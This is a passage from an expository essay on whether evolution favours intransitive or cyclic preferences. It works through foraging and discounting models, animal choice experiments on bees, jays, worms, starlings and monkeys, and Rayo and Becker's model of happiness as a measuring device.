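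3. Only the field and the garden are open. The garden gives it 92% and the field 90%, so it chooses the garden.

The bird therefore prefers the field to the thicket, the thicket to the garden and the garden to the field. This cycle arises because the thicket is a good choice only when the bird can fall back on the garden. If we rank the bird's plans instead of the places, the order is consistent: thicket with the garden in reserve (96%), garden (92%), field (90%), thicket alone (50%).

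Nobody can use this bird as a money pump either. Suppose a landowner controls the feeding places and charges for access. The bird starts with only the thicket, then pays to move to the field, then to the garden, then back to the thicket with the garden kept in reserve. It has paid three times to return to the thicket, but its chance of survival has risen from 50% to 96%. The landowner could lock the garden and start again, but that would be cheating, and a cheat can also take money from people with consistent preferences.

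The same example violates a principle called regularity, which requires that adding an option never make another option more likely to be chosen. The bird never goes to the thicket when only the field and the thicket are open, but it does when the garden is open too. In 2013 Pete Trimmer, a biologist at Bristol, modelled a predator choosing between herds that differ in how easy and how dangerous they are to attack. He showed that optimal behaviour can violate regularity even when he compared animals in the same condition.

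### Options that vanish or return

In the winter model, the animal's reserves change with its luck, and it takes those changes into account when choosing. McNamara, Trimmer and Houston (2014) produce a preference cycle without this dependence on reserves in *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour*. Their animal maximises its long-term rate of energy gain regardless of its condition. It chooses among up to three kinds of food, each with a handling time during which it can eat nothing else.

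| Option | Energy | Handling time | Energy per unit of time | Chance of disappearing | Chance of reappearing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 20 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.001 |
| B | 8 | 5 | 1.6 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| C | 18 | 10 | 1.8 | 0.5 | 0.001 |

The chances are per unit of time, and options come and go whether or not the animal eats them. A and C therefore don't last long, while B usually stays for a long time once it is there. To work out the best choices by hand, we can follow Huneman and Martens and assume that A and C are gone by the time the animal has finished a meal, that B stays if it is there, and that anything absent stays absent. This simplification distorts the example very little. For instance, C has only about a 3% chance of lasting while the animal eats one helping of B.

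Consider what the animal can gain over the next 20 units of time.

1. It finds A and B. A takes the whole period and yields 20 units of energy. Four helpings of B yield 32. It should choose B.
2. It finds B and C. Four helpings of B again yield 32. But if it eats C first, B will still be there afterwards, so it gets 18 from C and 16 from two helpings of B, a total of 34. It should choose C.
3. It finds A and C. If it eats C, it gets 18 and then has nothing to eat for the remaining 10 units of time. A yields 20. It should choose A.

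The animal chooses B over A, C over B and A over C. With all three on offer, it should eat C and then B twice, for a total of 34. Adding B therefore makes it switch from A to C, which violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, the condition that a preference between two options stay the same when a third is added.

*Inconsistent preferences can be preferred by natural selection*, the University of Bristol's public summary of the research, applies the idea to a property developer who buys, renovates and sells one house at a time. She may be right to prefer house B to house A when those are her only choices, but to prefer A when house C is also for sale, because the houses take different amounts of time to renovate. The summary also claims that if someone prefers an orange to a banana and a banana to an apple, we cannot tell whether they should prefer the orange or the apple, since each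 fruit takes a different time to handle. Different handling times alone would not make preferences inconsistent. If all three fruits were always available, a person who wanted the most energy per minute would rank them consistently by that rate. A cycle, in which the person prefers the apple to the orange, also requires that options can disappear and that current options help predict future ones.

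As with the bird, the inconsistency goes away once we describe what the animal expects. Huneman and Martens compare it to an example by the economist Amartya Sen. You would accept a distant acquaintance's invitation to tea, but you decide to stay at home when he mentions that you could also have cocaine. The extra offer changes what you believe about him, and so what you expect tea with him to be like. Similarly, an animal that sees B next to C learns that it will have something to eat after C. It always chooses the best available of four prospects: C followed by B twice (34), B four times (32), A (20), and C followed by nothing (18).

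Fawcett, Fallenstein and colleagues argue in *The evolution of decision rules in complex environments* that transitivity and the other conditions of rational choice concern one-off decisions, whereas an animal makes a long sequence of decisions throughout its life. The one-off decision that matters for fitness is between whole rules that specify what to do in every situation the animal might meet. A rule that picks B over A, C over B and A over C brings in more energy than its rivals, but the ranking of rules by energy intake is still transitive. Philosophers dispute whether redescribing options like this makes transitivity impossible to violate, but here it is not a trick to save the theory, because the added detail is about food, which the animal was maximising to begin with.

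The animal in this model is not a money pump, because choosing in a circle gets it more food than any fixed ranking of A, B and C would. This also means the model supports Gerard's position less than the paper's title suggests. Selection favours attention to future meals, and the choices look inconsistent only to an observer who ignores those meals.

The model also doesn't fit the human cycles in choice experiments very well. For Butler and Pogrebna's students, choosing one lottery did not take longer than choosing another, and the two lotteries in front of them did not indicate what they could choose later. The students may have been following a rule that made sense for foragers, as Fawcett and colleagues suggest animals may do in laboratory tests, but that would not explain why changing a few payments by a few pounds made most of the cycles disappear.

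### Risks that relatives share

Huneman and Martens discuss another apparent case of direct selection for irrationality, which they take from the philosopher Samir Okasha. In a simplified version, animals of type A always have five offspring, while animals of type B have nine or one with equal probability, so both types average five. If each B animal's outcome is independent of the others', about half have nine offspring and half have one, and type B grows as fast as type A.

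But suppose all B animals do well in mild winters and badly in harsh ones. After one mild winter and one harsh one, a single B animal has 9 × 1 = 9 descendants, while a single A animal has 5 × 5 = 25. (Parents die each year, so they aren't counted.) Type A will take over, even though both types have the same expected number of offspring in any given year. Long-run growth depends on the geometric mean, which is 5 for A and √(9 × 1) = 3 for B.

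Selection can therefore favour animals that treat two gambles differently although each gives the individual the same chances of the same outcomes. Expected utility theory does not allow this if the outcomes are numbers of offspring. When relatives share all of the risk, the theory is easy to repair by using the logarithm of the number of offspring as the utility function, because averaging logarithms ranks gambles in the same order as the geometric mean. This repair fails when some of the risk is shared and some is individual. Others have proposed measuring an animal's success relative to the rest of the population instead. Huneman and Martens object that the animal could hardly know how many others were taking the same gamble, as this would require, and conclude that we should not assume selection produces fitness-maximising individuals in such cases.

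This may be the best case for a conflict between evolution and the textbook theory of rational choice, but it does not produce cyclic preferences. Each type has a single long-run growth rate, so ranking types by growth rate is transitive. At most, it shows that evolved animals might be more cautious about some risks than others, and it is not obvious how that would keep anyone working.

### Ignoring the weaker evidence

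The choices so far have been consistent once we took the future or the fate of relatives into account. Konstantinos Tsetsos and his co-authors (2016) proposed a model in which the inconsistency is harder to explain away. In their model, a person estimates the value of options from a stream of evidence and tries to pick the one with the higher value. Random disturbance in the brain, which the researchers call late noise, corrupts the decision after the senses have processed the evidence.

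According to the model, people use selective integration, which means that at each moment they compare the latest evidence for the two options and discard information about the weaker one. A perfect calculator would instead add up all the evidence for each option. To see why discarding information can help, suppose somebody sees three pairs of numbers and has to say which column has the higher total.

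| | Option D | Option E |
|---|---|---|
| First pair | 6 | 5 |
| Second pair | 5 | 4 |
| Third pair | 4 | 5 |
| Full total | 15 | 14 |
| Total after dropping the lower number in each pair | 11 | 5 |

D is better, but only by 1. If late noise shifts the difference by a normally distributed amount with mean 0 and standard deviation 3, a person who adds everything up will choose E about 37% of the time. A person who drops the lower numbers sees a difference of 6 and will choose E only about 2% of the time. Dropping the lower numbers exaggerates the difference, so noise is less likely to reverse it.

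Selective integration discards information about the size of the wins. If F shows 7, 3 and 3 while G shows 1, 4 and 4, F has the higher total by 13 to 9. But after the lower number in each pair is dropped, G is ahead by 8 to 7. Adding everything up is therefore better when there is no noise. With enough late noise, selective integration gives the right answer more often, since the better option usually wins most of the comparisons too.

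The same rule can create cycles. Take three options with equal totals.

| | First number | Second number | Third number | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 2 | 4 | 12 |
| B | 4 | 6 | 2 | 12 |
| C | 2 | 4 | 6 | 12 |

When A is compared with B, A has the higher value in the first and third places, so A keeps 6 + 4 = 10 and B keeps only 6. B also leads C by 10 to 6, because B is higher in the first and second places, and C leads A by the same margin, because C is higher in the second and third. Someone using selective integration will therefore prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

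In three experiments, Tsetsos and his co-authors found that people did accumulate evidence in this way. Their fourth experiment used three equally valued options arranged so that each usually won against one rival and lost to the other, as in the table above. People made circular choices often enough to violate weak stochastic transitivity. People with more late noise also relied more heavily on selective integration, as one would expect if the strategy helped them cope with noise.

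Shifting rankings like the adviser's can violate that condition too. But Tsetsos and his co-authors had predicted the cycles from a model that explained other choices, while shifting rankings gave no reason to expect cycles from those particular options. So it is reasonable to take the result as evidence that the way people compare options really does give them cyclic preferences, if only briefly.

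The chooser's state and prospects stay the same from one pair to the next, so changes in them cannot explain away the inconsistency. A has the same numbers beside B as beside C, so "A beside B" and "A beside C" would be different options only in how the person compares them. A dealer who charged a small fee for every swap could make money from someone like this until they noticed. Despite this weakness, the strategy could still do more good than harm if such dealers were rare and noisy decisions were common.

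In Huneman and Martens's terms, selection would favour these cycles indirectly. Accuracy is the benefit and the cycles are a drawback, so anyone who could have the accuracy without the cycles would be better off. The evidence that selection was involved is also indirect. Tsetsos and his co-authors measured how accurately people chose and what they earned, not how many children they had, and their participants may have learned the strategy from experience. Either way, the strategy helps people judge which option is better, and would work equally well for someone who wanted very little.

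### Reversals over time

Many people would take $10 today over $15 tomorrow, but would choose $15 in eleven days over $10 in ten. If they still prefer the immediate $10 when the tenth day arrives, they will change their minds. Evolutionary researchers have tried to explain this reversal by the risk that a delayed reward never comes.

*Hyperbolic discounting* (Said, 2018) explains how the risk of losing a delayed reward determines its value. If you have a 60% chance of getting a delayed reward, you should value it at 60% of what it would be worth now. Suppose you know the hazard rate λ, which measures how likely the reward is to be lost at each moment, and that it is constant. The chance that the reward is still there after t days is then e^(−λt), which is also the discount factor, the share of its value that the reward keeps. An extra day of waiting multiplies the value by e^(−λ), whether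 it comes tomorrow or in ten days, so your choice between an earlier and a later reward won't change as time passes.

But people seldom know the hazard rate. Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, showed what happens if they treat it as unknown and give each possible rate a probability that falls exponentially. If k is the average rate, the probability density is (1/k)e^(−λ/k). To find the chance that the reward is still there after t days, we average e^(−λt) over all the possible rates:

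∫ e^(−λt) (1/k) e^(−λ/k) dλ = (1/k) ∫ e^(−λ(t + 1/k)) dλ = (1/k) × 1/(t + 1/k) = 1/(1 + kt)

where λ runs from zero to infinity. This is a hyperbolic discount factor, which falls quickly at first and then more slowly. It falls more slowly because a reward that has lasted a long time is probably one with a low hazard rate, so that one more day makes little difference.

With k = 1 per day, the value of each offer today is as follows.

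| Offer | Discount factor | Value today |
|---|---|---|
| $10 now | 1 | $10.00 |
| $15 tomorrow | 1/2 | $7.50 |
| $10 in ten days | 1/11 | $0.91 |
| $15 in eleven days | 1/12 | $1.25 |

A person who calculates like this will take $10 now over $15 tomorrow, and $15 in eleven days over $10 in ten, just as many people do. But it does not follow that they will change their minds on the tenth day. If the offer still stands by then, they have learned something about the risk. High hazard rates have become less likely, because under a high rate the offer would probably have been lost already. Multiplying the original density by e^(−10λ), the chance of lasting ten days at rate λ, gives another exponential distribution, with an average rate of 1/11 per day instead of 1. The discount factor for waiting one more day is now

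1/(1 + 1/11) = 11/12

and $15 tomorrow is worth $13.75. That is more than $10, so the person waits, as they had planned.

This holds for any delays. If a reward has lasted T days, the discount factor for waiting s more days is (1 + kT)/(1 + k(T + s)), which is the original factor for T + s days divided by the original factor for T days. Both offers have therefore risen in value by the same proportion, so their order stays the same. Someone who updates this way can discount hyperbolically all their life without ever going back on a plan.

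A real reversal requires a further failure. Suppose a man forgets what he has learned, and on the tenth day treats the hazard rate as if he knew no more about it than at the start. He again values $15 tomorrow at $7.50, and would rather have $10 now. A dealer can exploit this. The man starts with a promise of $10 in ten days, and pays 25 cents today to swap it for $15 in eleven. On the tenth day he pays $2 to swap back. He ends up with the $10 he was going to get anyway, and is $2.25 poorer.

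So Sozou's result makes hyperbolic discounting look reasonable, but not going back on one's plans. Selection might tolerate the failure to update in an animal that usually meets each opportunity once, with an unrelated risk each time. Such an animal would gain little from remembering how long an old offer had lasted. But this is a guess about why the failure did little harm, and it gives no reason to think the failure was useful. It also doesn't suit Gerard's purpose, because a man who abandons a larger reward for a smaller one today won't obviously work harder.

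### Inconsistency as a leftover

Perhaps selection never favoured human inconsistency and only failed to remove it. Fawcett and colleagues mention this explanation before offering their own. Bad decisions may reduce fitness so little that selection hardly acts on them, or the way the brain works may make the best decision impossible.

*Kludged* (Ely, 2011) gives a reason to doubt that evolution will find something better if it has enough time. A kludge is a small adaptation that compensates for a basic flaw in a design without removing the flaw. In Ely's model, accumulating kludges can keep behaviour permanently worse than it could be, even though arbitrarily large innovations keep occurring.

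A mistake can become hard to remove once other parts of a system compensate for it. Suppose an accountant finds that a spreadsheet formula counts every delivery charge twice. Instead of correcting it, she subtracts the extra charges at the bottom of the page, which makes the total right. When her successor corrects the formula, the total is wrong again, so he puts the mistake back. After twenty such patches, the only real improvement would be to rebuild the whole spreadsheet. Similarly, a brain might compare options one feature at a time because its ancestors did, with later adaptations preventing the worst results.

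Huneman and Martens point out that inheritance can also limit what selection can achieve. Sometimes the fittest individuals are those who inherit two different versions of a gene, one from each parent. Selection cannot fill the population with them, because some of their children will inherit two copies of the same version. If the best way of choosing depended on such a combination, some people would always lack it.

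Another possibility is that the inconsistency is new, or newly visible, because people now face choices unlike those of their ancestors. Huneman and Martens call this a mismatch and treat it as close to a trade-off, in which a quick rule does well in common situations and badly in rare ones. Modern laboratories may be full of situations that used to be rare. Houston, McNamara and Steer's *Do we expect natural selection to produce rational behaviour?* (2007) likewise treats some bad decisions as side effects, since selection depends on how well a rule performs overall. For example, starlings in the laboratory prefer options that lose them food but give them information. According to Vasconcelos, Monteiro and Kacelnik's *Irrational choice and the value of information* (2015), that information would benefit the birds if they could act on it.

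Explanations of this kind are easy to invent, as Huneman and Martens acknowledge. For any mistake an animal makes, someone can imagine an environment where the same choice would have been right and say that the animal evolved there. Fawcett and colleagues therefore want models that also predict which species should make the mistake most. If animals choose inconsistently because they expect options to appear and disappear, the inconsistency should be stronger in animals that feed on short-lived patches of fruit or nectar than in those that graze on grass.

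People's cyclic preferences between lotteries seem more likely to be a leftover that selection did not remove than a trait it directly favored. The cycles appear mainly with specially designed options, so they would seldom have harmed our ancestors, and learning can correct such mistakes before they do much damage. These facts don't prove that selection played no part, but they explain how the cycles could survive without being useful.

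No model like these has yet shown that cyclic preferences make an animal work more, because none lets the animal choose how hard to work. It is also hard to see how a model that did could improve on the simpler explanation that people have consistent preferences but are never satisfied. For example, two farmers, Maria and Ruth, might be equally busy and equally unlikely to feel that they are finished. Maria always wants more cattle. Ruth prefers sheep to goats, goats to cattle and cattle to sheep, so she spends her days at the market exchanging one for another. After twenty years, Maria has a large herd to feed her children, while Ruth has only as many animals as she started with, minus what she paid the dealers in fees.

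## Animal experiments on inconsistent choice

Animals can't adjust their choices to look sensible to an experimenter, and marketing doesn't influence them. If an animal prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, language and culture are not the cause. Many animals also breed quickly, so researchers can count their offspring.

Such experiments can show that an animal chooses inconsistently without showing that the inconsistency is adaptive. Suppose a mouse prefers seeds to berries, berries to beetles, and beetles to seeds, and neither hunger nor anything else about its situation explains this. It may be following a rule, such as taking the nearest food unless something much bigger is in sight, that feeds it better over its life than other rules would. In that case the rule is adaptive, and the circular preference may be one of its drawbacks. Gerard's second step requires the inconsistency itself to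 be adaptive, which is true only if choosing in a circle makes the mouse leave more young than it would with a consistent ranking and everything else the same.

### Circles in bees, jays and worms

Shafir (1994), in *Intransitivity of preferences in honey bees*, gave 15 honeybees a series of choices between pairs of artificial flowers that differed in depth and in how much sugar water they supplied. Three bees preferred flower A to B, B to C and C to D, but D to A. He suggested that bees compare flowers one feature at a time, much as Tversky's employer compares candidates. However, the count of three depends on an assumption about how the flowers rank in value, and the other 12 bees chose as if each flower had a fixed value for them.

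Bateson (2002) lists gray jays and honeybees among animals that violate even weak stochastic transitivity. In the jay experiment, 12 semi-tame wild birds in a Canadian park hopped into one of two wire tubes to fetch raisins, which they hid in nearby trees. Going deeper into a tube presumably seems more dangerous to a jay. Each bird made 50 choices between each pair of options.

| Nearer food | Deeper food | Average share of choices for the nearer food | Birds that usually chose the nearer food |
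|---|---|---|---|
| 1 raisin at 28 cm | 2 raisins at 42 cm | 71% | 12 of 12 |
| 2 raisins at 42 cm | 3 raisins at 56 cm | 82% | 12 of 12 |
| 1 raisin at 28 cm | 3 raisins at 56 cm | 48% | 6 of 12 |

If each option had a fixed value for the jays, they should have preferred the single near raisin to the three deep ones at least as strongly as they preferred it to the two. Perhaps they go deeper only when it brings much more food, such as two extra raisins rather than one.

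This is not quite a cycle, because on average the jays had no preference between one raisin and three. Three birds chose the three raisins more often than chance would usually produce, but a few such results are not surprising among 12 birds. The average shares around the circle are 0.71, 0.82 and 0.52, which add up to 2.05, only just above the triangle inequality's limit of 2. Rankings that shift but are always transitive could therefore almost explain the jays' choices.

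A better example of a cycle comes from *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a roundworm with 302 nerve cells. In *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* (2019), Iwanir, Ruach and colleagues put 100 to 200 worms in the middle of a dish with different smells or salts on different sides, waited an hour, and counted how many had gone to each. They tested all 378 pairs of 28 options (seven substances at various strengths, and a plain liquid). In more than 85% of pairs, the worms preferred the option that attracted them more when offered alone. But at certain strengths, they preferred trimethylthiazole to isoamyl alcohol, isoamyl alcohol to diacetyl, and diacetyl to trimethylthiazole.

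A group's choices can form a cycle even if no member's choices do, as can happen in majority votes. The worms were genetically identical, but they might still have had different rankings, so Iwanir and colleagues retested the few worms that had chosen T over D. Worms with a lasting preference for T would have chosen it again, but these mostly chose D. Fixed rankings that differ between worms therefore can't explain the cycle, although a ranking that shifts from moment to moment in every worm still might.

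The researchers also found a likely cause. When the whole dish smelled faintly of D, T attracted the worms much less, and when the background smell of D was stronger, T repelled them. A background of T did not change the worms' attraction to D. T therefore loses appeal when paired with D but not when paired with I. If each smell had weakened the other equally, the two effects would have cancelled out.

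The interference seems to happen mainly in one pair of smell neurons, AWA. Worms with defective AWA neurons avoided T even when D was absent. Worms without the receptor that AWA neurons use to detect D were attracted to T whether or not D was present. These tests used one smell in the background of another, and Iwanir and colleagues did not report repeating the full circle of choices in the mutant worms, so it is still an inference that interference in AWA produces the cycle.

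The cycles were also rare. Only 3% of the 243 combinations of three different substances that the researchers could classify with confidence were fully cyclic, although they warn that the figure depends heavily on the substances tested. The worms may also never meet these chemicals at these strengths in the wild. When researchers offered the same species real bacteria to eat, it chose as if maximising utility, according to *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods*. That test was stricter in one way, because it accounted for the amount of each food as well as the kind.

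The worm's cycle is good evidence of inconsistent choice, but not of any benefit from it, since nobody counted the worms' offspring. It also shows that a cycle needs no elaborate purpose, because two smells that interfere in a single pair of neurons seem to be enough to produce one. A worm that prefers D to T is only seeking food. People's cycles may have quite different causes.

### Hunger as a hidden cause

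Researchers can mistake state-dependent preferences, such as those that change with hunger, for incoherent ones. Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik (2004) argue in *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice* that animal experiments are especially prone to this mistake. Experimenters can describe the options to people, but animals have to learn about them by trying them repeatedly, and may become hungrier or fuller as they do so.

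The three biologists tested this with starlings. The birds chose between a large meal after a long delay and a small meal after a short one, and both options gave the same amount of food per second of delay. During training, the birds also met a decoy, a third, poorer option that may change how an animal chooses between the other two. The biologists used two decoys, one of which gave the birds more food overall than the other.

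Six starlings ate only what they earned. They leaned more towards the large meal after training with the decoy that left them less well fed, although the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06). Another six received extra food to make up the difference between the decoys, and the decoy they had trained with had no detectable effect on their preference. In a separate experiment without decoys, extra food alone changed how strongly birds preferred the large meal.

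With only six birds in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect of the decoys. But extra food alone reproduced the shift, so hunger is the better explanation.

Schuck-Paim and colleagues suspect that hunger or scarcity explains other findings too. In another experiment with gray jays, one group had collected about 62 raisins before the main test, and the other only about 25. The group with fewer raisins was more willing to go deep into a tube for three raisins instead of taking one near the entrance. The experimenters attributed this to bias from the earlier choices, but a jay with a small store has more to gain from a big reward and may sensibly take more risks to get it.

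This explanation works less well for the 12 jays described above. Every bird faced all three pairs, and the experimenter varied the order of the pairs evenly. The birds also collected the fewest raisins per visit when choosing between one raisin and two. That scarcity should have made them more willing to go deeper into the tubes, yet they mostly took the single raisin near the entrance. Schuck-Paim and colleagues do not claim that an animal's condition explains every inconsistency.

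Well-fed starlings also took longer to start working for the next meal. This gives some support to the idea behind Gerard's argument that dissatisfaction makes people work. But the hungrier birds worked more readily without any cyclic preferences, and so would Maria the cattle farmer.

### How common inconsistency is

When Bateson reviewed the evidence in 2002, the few tests on animals had all found irrational behaviour. Researchers have since also reported many transitive choices. *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods* cites examples from primates, birds, fish, bees, fruit flies, roundworms and slime moulds. In *Nonhuman Primates Satisfy Utility Maximization in Compliance with the Continuity Axiom*, four monkeys satisfied another condition of expected utility theory. Under this condition, a monkey that prefers A to B and B to C should like some gamble between A and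 C exactly as much as B.

Researchers still find inconsistencies when they look for them. *Rating enrichment items by female group-housed laboratory mice* reports a 13.3% rate of intransitive choices among 12 mice offered objects that encouraged foraging. *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals*, a 2025 methods paper, describes violations of transitivity as "relatively scarce", but it cites Regenwetter and colleagues for this, whose experiment was on students. It recommends that researchers report how often violations occur.

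An animal can also choose transitively between pairs and still be inconsistent in other ways. Slime moulds appear among the transitive species, but *Available and unavailable decoys in capuchin monkeys (Sapajus spp.) decision-making* also lists them, along with starlings, hummingbirds, honeybees and dogs, as species in which decoys reportedly change choices. Some of these decoy effects may be effects of hunger, as Schuck-Paim and colleagues argue about hummingbirds.

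An animal's past experience with an option can also distort its choices. In *Context-Dependent Preferences in Starlings*, seven birds chose between two options that delivered food equally quickly. One had been the better option in the setting where the birds learned about it, and the other had been the worse option in a different setting. The birds chose the previously better option about 70% of the time.

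*Choosing fast and simply* (Monteiro, Vasconcelos and Kacelnik, 2020) found that how fast a starling responds to an option predicts whether it will choose that option over another, and concluded that starlings do not construct their preferences at the moment of choice. If so, they remember a value for each option, and that value can reflect what else was available when they learned it. The preceding result does not mean that starlings work out their preferences by comparing the options in front of them, as Shafir thought honeybees might.

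### Rules that usually pay

Some animals make choices that seem to leave them with less food than they could have had. In *Factors Modulating the Occurrence of the Selective-Value Effect in Tufted Capuchin Monkeys*, D'Onofrio, Gastaldi and Addessi (2025) gave 12 capuchins a choice between a piece of a favourite food and the same piece plus some food they liked less. An animal shows the selective-value effect if it has no preference between the two offers, as though the extra food had no value.

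As a group, the monkeys preferred the larger offer in every condition. But when they liked the extra food much less than their favourite, eight of the 12 showed no reliable preference with ten seconds between offers. That number fell to five with 30 seconds between offers. When they liked the extra food almost as much as their favourite, one monkey showed no reliable preference with the shorter wait, and none did with the longer wait. The monkeys generally chose two pieces over one of the same food, so they could tell the amounts apart.

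The effect may be weaker than it appears from these numbers. Each monkey made about 60 of these choices in each condition, and even in the condition where eight seemed indifferent, the median monkey chose the larger offer 62% of the time. Some of the eight may have had a mild preference that 60 choices were too few to reveal.

D'Onofrio and colleagues suggest that a monkey with little time may skip the poorer food to reach its next chance at the favourite sooner, and that its need for particular nutrients may also matter. The effect of waiting time in their experiment fits the first idea, but earlier studies had mixed results on whether waiting time matters. The researchers did not look for cycles, and they leave the effect on fitness to future work.

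The case for an adaptive rule is stronger for the starlings that give up food for information they can't use. *To know or not to know?*, a 2024 review, reports that starlings and pigeons prefer an option that tells them early whether food is coming, even when it is five times less profitable than the alternative. Vasconcelos and colleagues found that starlings strongly preferred the informative option when the information came just after they chose, but not when it came just before the outcome.

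Learning an outcome early is often useful in the wild, because a predator that can tell its prey has escaped can give up the chase and look for something else. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bird takes one second to start a hunt and another ten to finish it. In the reeds, half of its hunts succeed, but the bird never knows which until the end. On the lawn, one in five succeeds, but the bird knows at once whether a hunt will work.

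| Where the bird hunts | Average time per hunt | Meals per minute |
|---|---|---|
| Reeds | 11 seconds | 2.7 |
| Lawn, if it can leave after bad news | 3 seconds | 4.0 |
| Lawn, if it must wait to the end | 11 seconds | 1.1 |

Always preferring early news will help a bird that is free to leave, but the bird will do badly in a laboratory that makes it wait. The rule could well be adaptive, although the review describes the interpretation of these experiments as still under debate. The starlings' choice is also consistent, because a bird that always picks the option with early news has a stable ranking, even though it gets less food in the laboratory as a result.

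### Counting offspring

Arbuthnott and colleagues did count offspring, but their fruit flies chose consistently. They let each male choose between two females from different inbred lines, testing all 45 pairs of ten lines. Of the groups of three lines, 95% were transitive, compared with the 75% expected by chance. Each male chose only once, to keep sexual experience from affecting later choices, so the ranking describes the males as a group. Males from an unrelated strain ranked the females in a similar order, and 99% of their groups of three were transitive, which makes it unlikely that individual males had very different rankings.

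The link between the males' choices and the number of offspring is weaker than the title *Mate choice in fruit flies is rational and adaptive* suggests. Males tended to mate with the more fertile females only when one line, which had many offspring but attracted few males, is excluded. The females' willingness to mate also influenced which pairs mated, and correcting for this removed almost all of the correlation between the males' choices and the number of offspring (r = 0.004). The males did have some preferences of their own, since in four of five comparisons they tended to spend more time near the more popular line even when both females were headless and could not respond.

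The experiment included no males with cyclic preferences, so even a strong correlation would show only that males choose fertile females, not that consistency gives them more offspring.

None of these experiments comes close to showing that inconsistency itself is adaptive. A proper test would need animals that differ only in whether their preferences are circular. The worms that lack the diacetyl receptor might be a start, if their preferences turn out not to be circular. Researchers could let them compete with ordinary worms for several generations and see which became more common. But the mutants would probably also be worse at finding food that smells of diacetyl, and the ordinary worms might win only for that reason.

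## Models of happiness as a device for keeping people striving

Maria, the farmer who always wants more cattle, works as hard as anyone with circular preferences and has built a large herd by doing so. She keeps working because each addition to the herd soon stops pleasing her. Psychologists call this hedonic adaptation, the return of happiness towards its earlier level after a gain or a loss. If natural selection favours it, Gerard could be right that evolution keeps people dissatisfied.

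The popular name for it, the "hedonic treadmill", comes from a 1971 essay by Philip Brickman and Donald Campbell. It describes a process, and reductholism, in *the hedonic treadmill and set point*, warns against confusing it with the separate idea that people inherit a fixed level of happiness. Even the process may be several processes. A man who loses a leg might recover his spirits because he expects less of himself, because he comes to value other things, or because he finds work he can do sitting down. *The Many Faces of Hedonic Adaptation* argues that such differences matter, since adaptation can be good or bad for people. The evolutionary models mostly concern one kind, in which the standard for a good result rises and falls with what a person can achieve. (How far people really adapt to higher incomes or to having children is a separate, empirical question.)

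### Happiness as a measuring instrument

*Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness*, by the economists Rayo and Becker (2007), presents the best-known model. It treats happiness as a tool for comparing courses of action. In a 2005 draft, they describe someone looking for fruit. She sees where the trees and the dangers are, chooses a route, and comes home with an amount of fruit that depends partly on her choice and partly on luck. The amount determines how happy she is, and she chooses the route that gives the most happiness on average. Selection "designs" this happiness only metaphorically. People whose feelings lead them to gather more leave more descendants, so their way of feeling spreads.

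Rayo and Becker assume two limits. The forager's happiness has a floor and a ceiling, because a brain can produce only so strong a reward. And when two options would bring her nearly the same happiness, she can't tell which is better and picks one at random. If she could sense her happiness perfectly, any signal that gave more happiness for more fruit would lead her to the same route.

Suppose a person's happiness runs from 0 to 1, she doesn't notice differences in it smaller than 0.1, and her harvests run from 0 to 100 kilos.

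| Happiness signal | Rise in happiness per kilo | Smallest difference she notices |
|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly from 0 to 100 kilos | 0.01 | 10 kilos |
| Concentrated between 45 and 55 kilos | 0.1 | 1 kilo |

The concentrated signal is ten times as sharp between 45 and 55 kilos, but useless elsewhere, because every harvest below 45 kilos gives her a happiness of 0 and every harvest above 55 gives her 1. This trade-off is worthwhile as long as most of her choices lead to about 50 kilos.

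Now suppose she discovers a richer valley, where her harvests range from 80 to 90 kilos. Every harvest there makes her as happy as she can be, so she can't tell a good route from a better one. If the sensitive part of the signal moves up to between 80 and 90 kilos, she can again distinguish 84 kilos from 85. But a harvest of 80 kilos, which used to delight her, now gives her no happiness. Her reference point, the harvest around which her happiness changes most, has to follow her success for her to keep choosing well.

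Rayo and Becker prove that when luck also affects the harvest, the best signal is even more extreme, with happiness jumping from its minimum to its maximum at a single harvest size. Suppose the best route yields 50 kilos on average and the next best 48, and luck makes both yields vary normally with a standard deviation of 5 kilos. With the evenly spread signal, the routes differ in expected happiness by only 0.02, which she won't notice. With a jump at 49 kilos, the better route makes her happy about 58% of the time and the worse one 42%, a difference of 0.16 that she will notice. With a jump at 90 kilos, both routes would almost never make her happy, and she could not tell them apart.

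Such a person would be either ecstatic or miserable, unlike most people. Rayo and Becker show that the curves are smoother if extreme feelings have drawbacks of their own.

### Why the standard rises

The jump in happiness should sit close to the average yield of the best choice, so anything that helps predict that yield should affect the reference point. If good and bad conditions persist from one season to the next, the best predictor may be the last harvest. The forager is then happy only when her new harvest is larger than the last. Since she already chooses the best route, whether this happens depends on luck, and her average happiness stays the same however rich she becomes.

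Other people's harvests are informative too, because they show how much of her result was due to the weather. When Rayo and Becker combine the two influences in their simplest case, the reference point becomes

her last harvest + the neighbours' average now − the neighbours' average last season

Suppose everyone has been gathering 50 kilos, and the neighbours' average rises permanently to 60 while her own harvest stays at 50. In the first season her reference point is 50 + 60 − 50 = 60, and she is disappointed. In the next it is 50 + 60 − 60 = 50, and her usual harvest is good enough again because she has got used to being poorer than her neighbours.

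A person who knew that a big harvest today makes tomorrow's harder to enjoy might hold back. Rayo and Becker mention two ways round this problem. She may not realise that she adapts, or her reference point may depend on what she could have gathered rather than what she did gather, so that idling would not lower it.

This only partly supports Gerard. An earlier version of the paper, *Evolutionary Efficiency and Mean Reversion in Happiness*, describes happiness as an incentive to pursue goals that favour reproduction. The blog post *Do We Get Used to Stuff, But Not Friends?* takes the economists' point to be that we must get hungry again before we will leave the couch to look for the next meal. That is very close to Gerard's idea. But the forager in the model never decides whether or how hard to work, and adaptation helps her by making her choose better.

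Losses give a reason to prefer the explanation in terms of measurement. If unhappiness were only there to make people work, selection would have no reason to let it fade after a misfortune, when they have the most work to do. In Rayo and Becker's model, a forager whose valley has dried up needs to distinguish 10 kilos from 11, so her reference point must come down. (Others have suggested that adaptation protects people from extreme emotional states, which would explain the fading of misery in a different way.)

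The economists built the model to explain habits and comparisons that psychologists had already described, so we would expect it to fit them. Neither limit on the forager's happiness comes from a measurement.

### Later work on the theory

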